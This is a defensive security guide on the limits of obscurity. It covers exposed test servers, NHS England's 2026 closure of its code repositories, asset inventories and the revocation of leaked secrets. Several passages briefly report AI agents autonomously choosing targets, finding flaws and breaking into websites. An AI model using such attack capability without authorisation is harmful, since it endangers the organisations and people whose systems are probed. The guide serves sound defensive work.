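A sceptic could argue that AI agents made no difference to people who relied on an unannounced address, because they already had no protection. Years before anyone had an AI agent, programs could try every IPv4 address in minutes and were looking up names from certificate logs within 73 seconds.

The sceptic is right about addresses, and also about weaknesses with a recognisable pattern, such as React2Shell. A program can test a million servers for that flaw without any information about what the companies that run them do.

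But finding the address is only the first step. A conventional scanner can record that Marit's test server responds and which software it runs. It won't recognise that a plain table of names, phone numbers and dates is a list of customers unless somebody has written a rule for that, and it won't connect the server with the old password in the company's repository. A person could do both in minutes, but only after deciding that this server, out of millions, was worth checking.

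The invented figures from earlier show how much that step matters. Suppose a scanner checks a million addresses for £100 and picks out 10,000 that might be interesting. If 1 in 1,000 of those holds something worth £5,000, there are ten finds worth £50,000 in total. Paying people £50 a look to go through all 10,000 would cost £500,000, while using agents would cost £5,000. The scan costs only £100 either way, so faster scanners would never have made the search profitable with people doing the looking.

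The tianpan.co blog post on obscurity illustrates the work that agents take over. A company has an internal address for issuing refunds that has been safe for ten years because hardly anyone knows about it. Then a colleague connects a coding agent to the company's internal wiki. When a junior engineer asks how refunds work, the agent combines a forgotten diagram from 2018, an exported chat and a half-written incident report into complete instructions for using the address. The post offers this only as an illustration and names no company. The agent in it also has an employee's access to internal documents, while an outsider's agent would have to work from public material, such as web pages and repositories.

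The recorded intrusions suggest that outsiders' agents can do this too. The agents in the Reuters case used public records to find the control panel they attacked. The agent that Unit 42 studied chose its own targets, but logins and safe settings stopped it.

It is harder to say how much protection agents have removed. Scheitle and colleagues collected their data in 2018, and Bin Tanveer and colleagues finished in April 2024, so neither study can show how quickly attackers now make sense of the servers they find. Agents have probably removed the most protection from systems that are easy to reach but take some reading to understand, such as test copies, internal tools and one-off applications. Obscurity already gave little protection to standard products with known flaws.

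### Delay and less noise

Keeping a server out of public records still reduces how many strangers contact it. In the experiment with unused addresses, 98.4% of the unwanted traffic to the provider's network went to the blocks the researchers had advertised. After four months, they withdrew the route announcements that had signalled to other networks that two of the blocks were in use. Scanning of those blocks became negligible within hours, even though a broader announcement still covered the same addresses.

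Hiding a server reduces noise more than danger. Over 90% of the traffic that Bin Tanveer and colleagues recorded consisted of pings, messages that only check whether a machine is there, and a determined attacker may account for very little of the total. Less noise still helps an owner who reads the server's logs, because a real attempt to log in is easier to notice among a hundred entries than among a million. The benefit is smaller on IPv4, where scanners can try every address whether or not it appears in a record.

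Hiding can also delay an attack. When a serious flaw becomes public, attackers who work from existing lists will reach the listed servers first, so the owner of an unlisted server may gain a few hours to install the update. A delay can be enough for material that will soon be public anyway, such as next week's press release. It helps much less with customer records, which stay sensitive for years.

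An owner can't plan around the delay, though, because it may last three minutes or ten years, and the owner can't tell when it has ended. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore still applies, and the protection has to come from a key or login that the owner can change. tianpan.co suggests asking whether an internal address would be safe if it appeared on the front page of the company's public documentation. Marit's test server would not be safe unless she put it behind a login and a firewall. She could then still keep the address private with no extra effort.

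## Deciding whether source code should stay public

An owner can also hide source code by making a public repository private. This choice is harder to judge than hiding a server, because organisations often publish code on purpose. Others can reuse public code and report faults in it, but an AI agent can also search every line for weaknesses to exploit. In spring 2026, NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, decided to make most of its code private.

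### NHS England's order

NHS England had published much of its software on GitHub so that other organisations could build on it. On 29 April 2026 it sent staff a guidance note, SDLC-8, that made every repository private by default from 11 May. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* reports that teams had until 6 May to request an exemption, and that they had to show an exceptional need and get formal approval from an engineering board.

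NHS England argued in the note that public repositories reveal design decisions, configuration details and other context that outsiders could exploit. It said the risk had grown because AI models can now read large amounts of code and reason about it, citing Claude Mythos as an example. A spokesperson described the restriction as temporary, "while we assess the impact of rapid developments in AI models", and said NHS England would still publish code where there was a clear need.

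An outside warning seems to have prompted the order. The Software Stewardship Lab, a non-profit that works to protect open-source software (software whose code anyone may read and reuse), had early access to Mythos. It found flaws in open-source software that the NHS uses, and its director, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, told NHS England about them. Harbuz said the flaws were not unique to the NHS but could seriously affect public services if someone exploited them. According to HSJ's *NHSE locks down ‘open source’ code over Mythos AI fears* (2026), one of the researchers who found the flaws said that restricting access to the code "will not improve security".

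AI may not have been the only reason. NHS England removed its open-source policy pages in December 2025, months before Anthropic announced Mythos, and called this a routine clean-up. A source in Digital Health News' *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages* (2025) instead cited security concerns and doubts about whether NHS England had the capacity to maintain open-source software. Making the code private would not fix a staff shortage.

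Saif Abed, a cybersecurity consultant, supported the order as a sensible temporary step. He also expected NHS England to publish an assessment of the threat and a funded plan to deal with it. Terence Eden, who had helped write the health service's open-source policies, thought managers had overreacted to a report of possible flaws. More than 2,000 people signed a petition against the closure.

It is unclear how much code NHS England closed at first. By 17 May, counts ranged from nearly 200 repositories to more than 850, according to *Open by Default After AI* (2026), a guest post for OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation.

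The order still appears to be in force. Näder (2026), in *Public code does not stay public by itself*, found no sign of a reversal by 23 November. At least 152 more repositories had disappeared from four NHS-related organisations since the start of September, and about a third of the organisations' repositories had disappeared since May. Some may have been removed for ordinary reasons, such as the end of a project. The missing material includes code for vaccination and screening services, but also documentation and the analysis behind health statistics. Publishing a statistical calculation helps an attacker much less than publishing the code of a running service, so a rule that covers both is hard to justify on security grounds alone.

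### The government's guidance

On 14 May, three days after NHS England's deadline, the Government Digital Service (GDS) published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. GDS sets standards for government websites and software. The guidance doesn't name NHS England, but Eden (2026), in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*, read it as a blunt rejection of the order.

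GDS accepts part of NHS England's argument. It agrees that published code can modestly reduce an attacker's uncertainty and speed up the search for flaws, and that AI may increase this advantage. But publishing code does not create the flaws, and GDS considers the main risk to be weaknesses that a system's owner can't fix quickly. It attributes this view to user research but gives no figures, so "modestly" is a judgement.

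GDS therefore tells departments to keep code open by default. A team that wants an exception has to write a short threat model that identifies the attacker, what publishing the code would add, and a realistic path to harm. The exception should cover as little code as possible and have an end date, after which the team needs fresh approval. NHS England's order instead requires a team to justify publishing.

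Public code also has to meet a minimum standard. Before a repository and its system go public, GDS expects a team to have:

- a named owner and a plan that states how long the team will support the code;
- a security contact, instructions for reporting flaws and a process for handling the reports;
- no secrets in the code, automatic controls that stop people adding them, and no sensitive details such as internal machine names, address ranges, administrators' pages or security thresholds;
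- evidence of secure design, such as a threat model, safe default settings and limited access rights;
- automated checks for secrets, known flaws and outdated components, and protection against unchecked changes to the main code;
- agreed deadlines for fixing serious flaws, and the ability to show that it meets them;
- a clear label on any code that nobody maintains, with any service still running on that code either shut down or assigned to an owner who will update it.

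GDS lets each team set its own repair deadlines, but its case for openness depends on fast repairs. A team that allows itself 90 days to fix a critical flaw could meet the standard and still give an attacker plenty of time to exploit it.

The guidance is also awkward for public code that falls below the standard. GDS says publication helps attackers most where maintenance is weak and fixes are slow, yet it doesn't accept closure as a remedy, and only a well-maintained system can qualify for an exception. GDS's answer is to provide the missing staff or retire the system, which is right in the long run, but either could take months. A short closure might help in the meantime if few people had copied the code. But managers may treat the closure as the repair, and GDS warns that closure can become permanent because private code becomes less fit to publish over time and takes more work to reopen.

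GDS has little power to enforce this guidance. OpenSSF notes that GDS standards apply across government but are enforced inconsistently, and that NHS England has considerable independence. The further withdrawals since September suggest that the guidance has not changed NHS England's approach.

### The case for closing code

Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, argued for closing source code before NHS England did. It closed its own code in April 2026 after five years as open source. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet compares publishing code to handing attackers the blueprints to a vault, arguing that an AI model can search a whole codebase more persistently than any person.

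The argument for closing source code is strongest when it rests on how long repairs take. Attackers need only one usable flaw, while the owner has to find and fix as many as possible. AI makes flaws easier for both to find, but people still have to confirm each one, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything. If the code is closed, outsiders have to test the running service, which is slower and easier to notice, while the owner can still have a model read all of the code. Closing the code can therefore help even if it lasts only a few months and hides only part of the system.

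There is good evidence that finding flaws has become much easier and that people can't keep up. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites CyberGym, an academic test in which language models found under 20% of flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Anthropic's own scans of important software projects produced more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months, of which its staff had reviewed only about 6,000. Many of the rest may be false alarms, but an attacker with a similar model could produce a similar list and would not have to review all of it.

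Open development can also reveal a flaw before everyone has fixed it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which weakens the practice of keeping flaws quiet until a fix is ready. A change to public code can be a clue because it shows which lines the developers thought were wrong. This is a serious problem for software that thousands of organisations install for themselves, since each of them has to update. It matters less for a website with one operator, who can fix the live site before publishing the changed code. Madhavapeddy recommends releasing fixes faster.

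Pumfleet adds that different AI scanners report different flaws, so a company can't tell when its code is safe. This worry is reasonable because an attacker may use a scanner the company didn't. But it applies equally to private code, and running several scanners would reduce the problem for both.

Cal.com's closure probably hides more than NHS England's does. The company still publishes a version for hobbyists, but it had already rewritten the login and data-handling parts of the version its customers use, so old copies of the public code are a poor guide to the parts that matter most. But Pumfleet doesn't report that anyone used the public code to attack Cal.com, or that attacks fell after the closure. Discourse (2026), which makes open-source forum software, suspects that businesses like Cal.com close their code mainly because of competitors, investors and the trouble of managing a community,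 though it offers no evidence about Cal.com's motives.

### The case for keeping code open

Closing a repository doesn't remove the copies people have already made, so an attacker who wanted the health service's code in May can probably still get it. Eden reported that a friend had archived all of the service's repositories before they closed. *nhsx mirror* on GitHub has copies of code from NHSX, a former NHS technology unit, and a program for copying the repositories of organisations that sometimes take them down.

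However, copies go out of date. A copy from May doesn't contain code written in October, and it may describe parts of the system that no longer exist. The argument from copies is strong against NHS England's sudden closure of old repositories, but it doesn't apply to a new project that a team keeps private from the first day.

Attackers can also work without the source code. FSFE's *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026), a statement by a group that campaigns for free software, points out that they can still analyse running systems and the outside components those systems use. Discourse makes the same argument about websites, which send much of their code to every visitor's browser. The agents in the Reuters case apparently broke into companies' websites from outside, but most of their attempts failed and the successful ones were slow. Nobody has reported how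 much faster the agents would have been with the source code, so the case doesn't show how much closing the code would hinder attackers.

More people can review open code. Discourse says that hundreds of outside developers have contributed security fixes over 13 years, and that it has seen no evidence that publishing its code made it less secure. Most of those years came before AI agents could search code well, so this record is weak evidence about the present danger. In one monthly release in 2026, the company fixed 50 security issues it had found with an OpenAI model. The model had to prove each suspected flaw with a test on a working copy of the software before a person reviewed the flaw.

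Discourse's own staff ran the scans and could have done the same with private code. The 50 fixes are therefore better evidence that owners should search their code with AI than that they should keep it public, which is how Discourse presents them. Owners can afford the scans, since Discourse puts the cost of a full one at about $2,000 at list prices, or $50 through a subscription. It paid tens of thousands of dollars for outside security reviews the year before.

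Open projects can still get some help that closed projects would have to arrange themselves. Anthropic now offers regular free scans to open-source projects that sign up, and government teams in the UK pilot could send public code to AI companies with little extra review. But public code can still go unchecked, as the Planning Inspectorate's long-exposed credential shows.

GDS also worries that private repositories create a false sense of security and make fixes seem less urgent. This fits GitGuardian's finding that internal repositories are far more likely than public ones to contain hard-coded credentials, although privacy may not explain the whole gap. Closing the code still removes one of the few pressures on an already careless organisation to improve its habits.

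Most of the people quoted as opposing closure had promoted open source for years, and Cal.com had a commercial interest in defending its decision. Neither side cites a comparison of attacks on open-source services with attacks on similar closed-source ones. On the available evidence, closing code that has been public for years gains little. Keeping new code private may gain more, but only if the owner uses the extra time to find and fix flaws.

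### A decision procedure

An owner can settle most cases by taking four steps in order. The first three are needed whether the code ends up public or private, so an owner who starts by debating whether the code should be public may delay the more useful work.

1. **Remove and revoke secrets.** The search has to include the history as well as the current files. DWP's *Open-Source Code Publishing Policy*, the rules of the government department that pays benefits, requires an automated scan of both before publication. The owner must revoke any secret that has ever been public, even if the repository is about to become private.
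2. **Remove internal addresses and similar details.** These include the names of private machines, the locations of administrators' pages and any real personal data in tests.
3. **Check that an owner can fix reported faults.** Somebody must be responsible for the code, outsiders must have a way to reach that person, and the person must have time to make repairs. If not, the organisation should find someone or retire the system.
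4. **Ask what publication adds for a named attacker.** "Hackers with AI" is too vague. A useful answer states who the attacker is, what they would learn from the code that they couldn't easily learn otherwise, and what harm they could then do. If the answer is convincing, the owner should close only the part that causes the problem and set a date to review the decision.

*Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data's code to open source* (Stevens, 2026) describes how a team at the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government opened a repository in 2026 that it had at first kept private for commercial reasons. The code manages data for a scheme that houses Ukrainian refugees. Automated scans found no secrets. The team replaced the email addresses in its test data, made sure that any names were obviously invented, consulted the ministry's security staff, and added a link for reporting flaws.

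Reading the whole history would have taken too long, so the team copied the current files into a new repository with an empty history and archived the old one. This is a good shortcut for code that has always been private, but it would not help Marit, whose old versions have been public since June. Stevens also found moving useful because GitHub gives public repositories free scanning for flaws and stronger protection against adding secrets.

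**A public website.** Pellow Boats' booking code fails the first step because the old database password is still in the history and still works. Marit needs to revoke it, along with the email key in the calendar script. She should then delete the note about the test machine. Since somebody may have copied the note, she should also switch the machine off or put it behind a login and a firewall. As the only developer, she is the obvious owner, but she needs to publish a contact address and arrange cover for when she is away.

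The most likely attacker is a criminal who wants the customer list. The public code would show them how the server handles logins, including mistakes such as the "trial" setting that skips them. But a visitor to the live site would see the open bookings without reading any code, and the site sends the calendar script to every browser anyway. Closing the repository would protect Pellow very little, and it would take the calendar away from the other two boat-hire firms, which have a good reason to report faults in it. Marit should fix the setting and leave the code public.

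Suppose a council's fraud-detection code sends every hardship grant claim above £500 to staff for checking. If the code were public, a claimant with invented expenses could read the exact limit and ask for £495 every time. Without the code, the claimant would have to find the limit by submitting false claims, each of which leaves a record and might lead to an investigation.

This is a specific and realistic path to harm, and a software update can't remove it, because the rule contains no mistake to fix. It simply works less well once claimants know it. Government policies already treat such code differently. DWP prohibits publishing code that reveals its anti-fraud rules, and the government's general guidance, *Making source code open and reusable*, gives code that protects against fraud as an example of what teams may need to keep closed. *Coding in the open*, the standard for the courts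 service (HMCTS), lets teams close such code where its effectiveness relies on secrecy, but treats the closure as temporary.

The council still has no reason to hide the whole system. It can publish the program that receives claims and applies the rules, and keep the £500 limit in a private settings file. The limit then works rather like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle, because the council can change it quickly. But it is a weak key, because employees know it and regular claimants may work it out, so the council should also check a random sample of smaller claims. It could announce this check, because claimants still couldn't tell which claims the sample will include.

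## Finding and closing your own forgotten servers

Marit can switch off her test machine in an afternoon because she set it up and remembers where it is. In a larger organisation, dozens of people may have rented servers, and some of them have since left. The organisation first has to confirm who may examine and close its systems, then list them, compare the list with what outsiders can see, find an owner for each system, and close or protect it. It has to repeat these steps on a schedule.

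### How soon strangers probe a new server

The University of Dhaka put a decoy server online with two remote-login services open, to record who tried them. The first attack came in under an hour, according to *What we learned from 63,000 attacks in 12 days* (2026) from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry. In 12 days the decoy received 63,247 hits from 4,262 addresses. Many attackers tried default or common passwords.

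The post also claims that strangers will find any exposed system within minutes, which is faster than the university measured. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, makes the same claim in CSO Online's *CISA asks CISOs* (2025), based on the institute's monitoring data. He lists the top targets as remote-login services with weak passwords, admin pages on devices such as cameras and firewalls, and remote desktop tools.

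A server that has only an IPv6 address may take longer to find, because nobody can try every address. But it can reveal its address by contacting a public time server to set its clock. In *Cleaning the NTP Pool* (2026), researchers contacted public time servers from a series of fresh IPv6 addresses, and some of the servers' operators then scanned those addresses. The median delay before a scan was about 14 hours for two groups of scanners and 22 hours for a third. These figures cover only the 945 addresses that were scanned, so they don't show how likely a scan is.

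Most probes do not lead to an attack. The *Mirage field report* from OffSeq, a company that runs decoy servers, counted more than seven million events a week on five decoys in July 2026 and concluded that almost none were real attempts to exploit a flaw. In Dhaka, only 14 cases led to an attempt to download malware. But scanners work quickly. On 31 January 2026, the SANS Internet Storm Center recorded one that made nearly 1,000 requests in 10 seconds for files that careless administrators often leave exposed.

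These measurements show that an owner should set up the login before connecting the server, because there may be less than an hour to do so afterwards. They don't show how soon a person or an AI agent works out what the server holds.

### Confirm authority

Examining a system without permission can be a crime, even if the aim is to protect it. In Britain the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised access to any computer, including one that a supplier runs for a customer. A senior manager should therefore sign a short note that lists the domains, address ranges and cloud accounts to check, the kinds of test staff may run, and whom to call if something breaks.

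The note should also name someone who is allowed to take a system offline without waiting for its owner. Otherwise, an employee who finds exposed customer records on a Friday evening can do little except send emails until Monday.

Getting approval for the checks can take longer than running them. The NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence 2.0* (2025) describes a trial of 10 commercial monitoring products with 27 organisations. The agency found it easier to persuade companies to give their products away than to get organisations to accept them. Several organisations worried about the scanning and needed approval from security staff or a change board.

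The NCSC answers that anyone can scan an internet-facing system at any time, with or without approval. This is convincing for a light check, which strains a server no more than an ordinary visitor does. It is less convincing for tests that send a harmless version of an attack to see whether a flaw is exploitable. Those tests can disrupt a fragile system, so they should have separate approval.

### Build the inventory

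An asset inventory is an organisation's list of its internet-facing systems and who owns each. The NCSC's *Asset management* dates from 2021, but the agency's 2025 advice on retiring systems still refers readers to it. It recommends drawing on several kinds of record, because each misses something:

- Domain records give the names that the organisation has set up and where each one points. They miss machines that have only a numerical address.
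- Cloud accounts show what is running now, named or not, but only in the accounts that the security team knows about.
- Certificates show which names somebody wanted browsers to trust. Old ones may belong to machines that no longer exist.
- Invoices and cloud bills reveal services that a department bought for itself. They miss free services, where the NCSC warns that staff could store data with little oversight.

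Developers are worth asking too, since they often remember machines that appear in none of these records.

Each inventory entry needs the system's name and address, its purpose, the data it holds, its owner and the date someone last confirmed it exists. The NCSC recommends including the confirmation date because a stale entry may point to a machine that nobody updates. It also recommends making one person responsible for the whole inventory, because departments tend not to coordinate otherwise. A complete inventory would be very useful to an attacker, so staff should be able to look up their own systems but not download the full list.

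### Compare it with what outsiders can see

The next check has to run from a connection outside the organisation, because staff and outsiders may see different things through a firewall. One organisation in the NCSC trial looked at screenshots of its pages as outsiders saw them and found a fault in a service that was meant to look different from inside and outside.

Names that are visible from outside but missing from the inventory need attention first. Entries marked as retired are also worth testing, because another organisation in the trial found that several old websites it thought it had shut down were still running.

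The gap between the two lists can be large. One charity had two names on record with the NCSC, and a monitoring product found nearly 250 active ones. For a large private company, a product found more than 70 extra addresses (a 44% increase) and 80 extra names (a 250% increase). These comparisons may exaggerate how much the organisations had forgotten, because they start from the lists given to the NCSC, and the organisations' own records may have been more complete.

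### Buying a monitoring service or doing the work in-house

A monitoring service repeats the outside search continuously, so no employee has to remember to do it. It also uses techniques that a small team may not know. In the trial, NCSC staff heard comments such as "I don't know how they found out about those domains". Some of these services have free tiers.

Doing the work in-house takes staff time but little else, because anyone can read the domain records and certificate logs. Employees also know what the odd-looking names refer to, such as one created for last year's conference. Ullrich considers public indexes of internet-facing machines helpful but no substitute for regular scans of the organisation's own systems from outside.

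British organisations have lost two free tools, the NCSC's Web Check and Mail Check. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Set to Retire Web Check and Mail Check Tools* (2025) reports that the NCSC planned to close both by 31 March 2026, because it now provides only what the market can't or what only its position in the intelligence services makes possible. The NCSC still runs Early Warning, a notification service that organisations commit to joining when they sign the UK government's *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge*.

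No single product finds everything. When the NCSC compared products, each usually found some systems that the other had missed, although both found most of them. That overlap allows a rough estimate of what neither has found. If one search finds n₁ systems, another finds n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m

Suppose a product finds 400 systems, the organisation's own search finds 380, and 340 are on both lists. Together, the searches found 440 different systems, and the formula gives an estimated total of about 447, so roughly seven remain unknown. The formula assumes the searches are independent. If both rely on certificate logs, both will miss any machine that never had a certificate, and the true total will be higher.

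A company the size of Pellow Boats needs only its cloud bill and domain account to find its forgotten servers. An organisation with hundreds of names should try a discovery service, starting with a free tier, and keep it if it finds things that staff missed. Outpost24's *EASM Buyer’s Guide 2026* lists seven questions for buyers from an NCSC guide, including how the product discovers systems and how current its data is. Outpost24 also answers the questions, but it sells such a product, so its answers deserve less weight than the questions themselves.

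Buyers should also ask whether the product explains how it found each system, because missing explanations made the findings harder to act on in the trial. They should be sceptical of severity ratings too. The ratings varied considerably between products, and the NCSC points out that a supplier has a motive to rate more problems as serious.

### Find an owner for each system

The quickest way to find a server's owner is usually to check who approves its bill. If that doesn't work, the cloud account may record who created the machine, and the certificate request may include a name. The owner has to be a current employee who can decide whether to keep the system, not a team mailbox that nobody reads.

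If nobody claims a system, the organisation can block outside access and wait for a complaint. This quickly identifies the owner of anything in daily use. It works badly for a system people need once a year, such as an enrolment form, so the block should be easy to undo and last more than a few days before anyone deletes the system.

According to CSO Online, CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, advises owners to consider whether the exposed system is essential, what business need justifies the exposure, whether the organisation can restrict access or secure it better, and whether the software is up to date. If the owner can't name a business need, the system should come off the internet.

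### Deleting a server or switching it off

Switching a server off takes minutes and is easy to reverse. But the data stays on its disk, storage charges may continue, and somebody can turn the machine back on after it has missed a year of updates. Deleting the server and its disk removes these problems, but also destroys anything on it the organisation later finds it needed.

Most forgotten servers are best switched off now and deleted on a fixed date, perhaps 30 days later. The NCSC's *Decommissioning assets* (2025) advises making a backup first, including the configuration and firewall rules, and testing the plan for restoring it. Any replacement should be working before staff do anything irreversible. After the deletion, somebody should check that the system is gone and update the inventory. If an outsider may already have got in, the organisation should postpone the deletion and keep the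 disk and logs for investigators.

Closing a server also means cleaning up what it leaves elsewhere. The UK government's *Retiring service components securely* includes removing users' access and shutting down domains. Any secrets on the machine need revoking separately, because switching it off doesn't stop them working on other systems.

### A private network or a login page

If a system has to keep running but only staff use it, the organisation can move it behind a private network (often called a VPN), which admits only approved people or devices. Strangers then can't reach the program, so a flaw in its login page is much less dangerous. However, every user has to set up the connection, and the gateway faces the internet, so it needs prompt updates and a second login factor. The FortiGate attacker used stolen passwords for remote staff to enter internal networks.

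A login page suits customers and partners, who can use it from any browser. It can also limit each person to one system, whereas a poorly configured private network lets everyone inside reach every system on it. But strangers can still reach the login page and try to bypass it.

A separate login service in front of the program has some of the advantages of both. CISA (2023) ordered US federal agencies either to take management pages for network equipment off the internet or to protect them with an access check separate from the page, and recommended the same to everyone else. Because the check is separate, an attacker can't get past it by exploiting a flaw in the equipment's own software.

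A password alone is a weak barrier, whichever option the owner chooses. CISA's *Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals* (2025) call for a second factor wherever a system supports one. They rank methods that resist fake login pages, such as hardware security keys, highest, followed by codes or prompts in a phone app, with text messages as a last resort. For Marit's test machine, which has two users, a private network would be simple and would leave nothing visible to strangers.

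### Five common failures

Common signs of a test system that holds copies of real data are a name containing "test", "dev" or "old" and a customer receiving an email from a system that isn't supposed to be live. The owner should block access first and then replace the records with invented ones. A test server also needs its own end date. The NCSC advises retiring it along with the live system it served, but that isn't enough when the trial ends first, as Marit's did while the live booking system carried on.

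**Default passwords** are likely on any device whose login page still shows the manufacturer's standard welcome screen. CISA advises changing them before connecting a device to any network, and rates this step as low-cost, simple and high-impact. If a password can't be changed, the owner needs other protection, such as a firewall, and should watch the device's logs for login attempts.

**Domain records that point at deleted services.** If a college cancels the cloud service that hosted its open-day website but forgets the domain record, a stranger may be able to claim the abandoned name or address and publish pages under the college's own name. The usual sign is a hosting company's error page at an address the college no longer pays for. In its March 2026 guide to domain records, NIST, the American standards institute, advises administrators to check regularly for such records and delete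 them when they are no longer needed. It is safest to delete the record before cancelling the service. For a whole domain or a delegated part of one, NIST suggests keeping the retired name registered but unused for a time, so that an impostor can't register it.

**Suppliers' servers.** An organisation's logo on a server it doesn't rent is a strong sign that a supplier runs the server, as is a certificate that the organisation's staff never requested. One organisation in the NCSC trial found a forgotten recruitment website because the product detected the organisation's branding on it. An organisation can't change a supplier's server, but it can ask who maintains it, write a deadline for repairs into the contract, and remove its own domain record if the supplier doesn't respond. It should get permission before testing the server. Some monitoring products don't allow customers to examine systems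 they don't own, and the NCSC found a lack of guidance on how to monitor suppliers responsibly.

Website owners sometimes mistake a robots.txt file for protection. They use this file to ask search engines and other automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. Well-behaved crawlers comply, but others can ignore the request, and the server still gives the pages to anyone who requests them. Search engines may also list a page's address if another site links to it. The file is public, so listing a confidential folder there reveals its location. Owners should check for entries that name an administrators' page, a backup or an internal report. They should put a login in front of that material and then remove the entry, since removing the entry alone would leave the folder open.

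### A worked example

A hypothetical college finds 520 server names in public records. Of these, 460 match its inventory and 60 are unexplained. An employee visits the 60 from outside the college's network, which takes three hours at three minutes each. Thirty-five respond, and 20 of those show their contents without a login.

Eight of the 20 are old open-day and event sites that the college meant everyone to read, so the emergency is smaller than it looks. The other 12 are test copies and internal tools, three of which hold real students' records. Of the 15 systems with a login, four belong to suppliers. The college checks the other 11 and finds that two still accept the manufacturer's default password.

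The 25 names that don't respond also need sorting. Three have domain records that point to cloud services the college has cancelled, eight have records that point to addresses it still controls, and 14 appear only in certificate logs.

| Group | Number | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test copies and internal tools with no login | 12 | Block outside access; keep disks and logs if real data was exposed | Same day |
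| Systems with a default password | 2 | Block outside access and change the password | Same day |
| Records for cancelled cloud services | 3 | Delete the domain record | Same day |
| Old public websites | 8 | Find an owner, then update or retire | One week |
| Suppliers' systems with a login | 4 | Ask the supplier who maintains them | One week |
| Other systems with a login | 9 | Find an owner, install updates, add a second factor | One week |
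| Silent names at addresses the college controls | 8 | Test again and find an owner | One month |
| Names only in certificate logs | 14 | Note them as gone | One month |

The same-day work covers 17 names and takes a little over four hours at 15 minutes each, so one person with authority to act could complete the search and the urgent repairs in a long working day. The college can block the 12 open systems before finding out who owns them. It should also tell its data protection officer that day about the three with students' records, because British law generally allows 72 hours to report a breach of personal data that puts people at risk.

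The old public websites can wait a few days because they reveal nothing confidential. They shouldn't wait much longer, since an abandoned site may run software with known flaws. A machine that didn't respond may still be a risk, because it may be off only for the weekend or may respond to a type of connection that the employee's browser didn't try.

The college should still run the same checks on the 460 names that matched, because a server can be in the inventory and require no login. It should start with the servers that hold personal data. It also needs to scan its own address ranges for machines that have no name, which a comparison of names can't find.

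### Repeat on a schedule

If staff look for forgotten servers at regular intervals and new servers appear at random times, a forgotten one goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. That is about 15 days with monthly checks, three and a half days with weekly checks, and 12 hours with daily checks. At the rate the decoy in Dhaka recorded, the server would receive roughly 79,000 hits in 15 days, 18,000 in three and a half days, and 2,600 in 12 hours.

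A reasonable routine is an automatic daily alert for new certificates and domain records, a weekly outside scan, and a monthly comparison with cloud bills. The NCSC suggests that weekly collection may be enough for servers, because they change less often than desktop computers. Every owner should confirm once a year that their systems are still needed. Owners who don't reply have probably changed jobs, and their systems need new owners.

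Outsiders will sometimes notice a problem first. CISA recommends that organisations provide a public email address or web form for reporting security faults. They can list it in a standard file called security.txt. Replying promptly matters as much as providing the address, because a researcher who hears nothing may give up.

Even a daily check is slower than the first probe in Dhaka. The NCSC therefore recommends registering each system before or when it is first used. An organisation can enforce this by refusing to issue a domain name or certificate until the system is in the inventory with an owner. If the entry also requires an end date, somebody will get a reminder when the trial is over.

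## Finding, revoking and replacing leaked secrets

Switching off Marit's test machine doesn't stop her old database password from working, because the live booking system still accepts it. Leaked secrets need their own procedure. The organisation searches every place where secrets collect, ranks what it finds, issues replacements and moves its systems to them. It then revokes the old secrets, checks the logs for misuse, and only then cleans up the places where the secrets appeared. Many owners start with the cleanup and never revoke the secrets.

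### Why deleting the line does not undo a leak

In autumn 2025 Truffle Security found more than 22,000 working secrets on the code-hosting sites GitLab and Bitbucket, and reported them to their owners and to the services that had issued them. Its paper *Leaked and Still Live* reports that 80.9% of the secrets still worked six months later. Most developers (63.7%) had done nothing. In a third of the repositories with working secrets, somebody had replaced the secret in the current file but left it readable in the history. A few owners had deleted the repository, made it private or rewritten its history, but the secrets still worked.

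Hiding a repository does not make its leaked secrets safe, because other people may already have copied them. Truffle Security estimates that automated scanners find a new key on GitHub within about five minutes. Forks, which are copies of a repository under other people's accounts, also keep secrets that are removed from the original. After Chen and colleagues reported the secrets they had found in agent skills, the developers of 107 repositories removed them, but the same secrets remained in more than 50 forks.

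Website owners also remove leaked keys without revoking them. Demir and colleagues emailed the organisations whose keys they had found on web pages, then checked the pages and keys every day. Within two weeks, the number of keys on the pages fell by 50%, but the number of working keys fell by only 26%. Some owners may have thought that removal was enough, while others used the same key elsewhere and didn't want to break anything.

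A check after 172 days found that exposures had risen again, from 706 to 1,019, probably because some sites had accidentally republished old keys. Over the same period, the number of working keys fell from 865 to 660. Republishing an old key is dangerous only if the owner removed it from the site without revoking it.

Leaked secrets can keep working for years if nobody warns their owners. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that over 64% still worked in January 2026, compared with nearly 70% a year earlier. Some of them probably protect abandoned hobby projects whose owners have no reason to act. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) gives another explanation, that teams leave secrets in place because replacing them risks an outage. A good procedure for replacing secrets has to reduce the risk of an outage.

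### Search every place where secrets collect

The search should start with whatever strangers can already read, since those secrets are in the most danger. It then moves on to internal material:

- **Current code and its full history.** The search should cover every branch (a parallel version of the code) and old repositories that nobody works on. Employees' and contractors' personal accounts matter too, if they have used them for work.
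- **Built web files.** These are the files that the website actually sends to visitors, including bundles.
- **Container images, such as Docker images.** Each image consists of layers, and deleting a file in a later layer leaves it readable in the earlier one, much as Git keeps a deleted line.
- **Tickets, chat and shared documents.** Attachments need checking as well as messages, because some are whole settings files.
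- **Developers' laptops and build machines.** A build machine turns source code into a finished program, and usually holds secrets so that it can publish the result.

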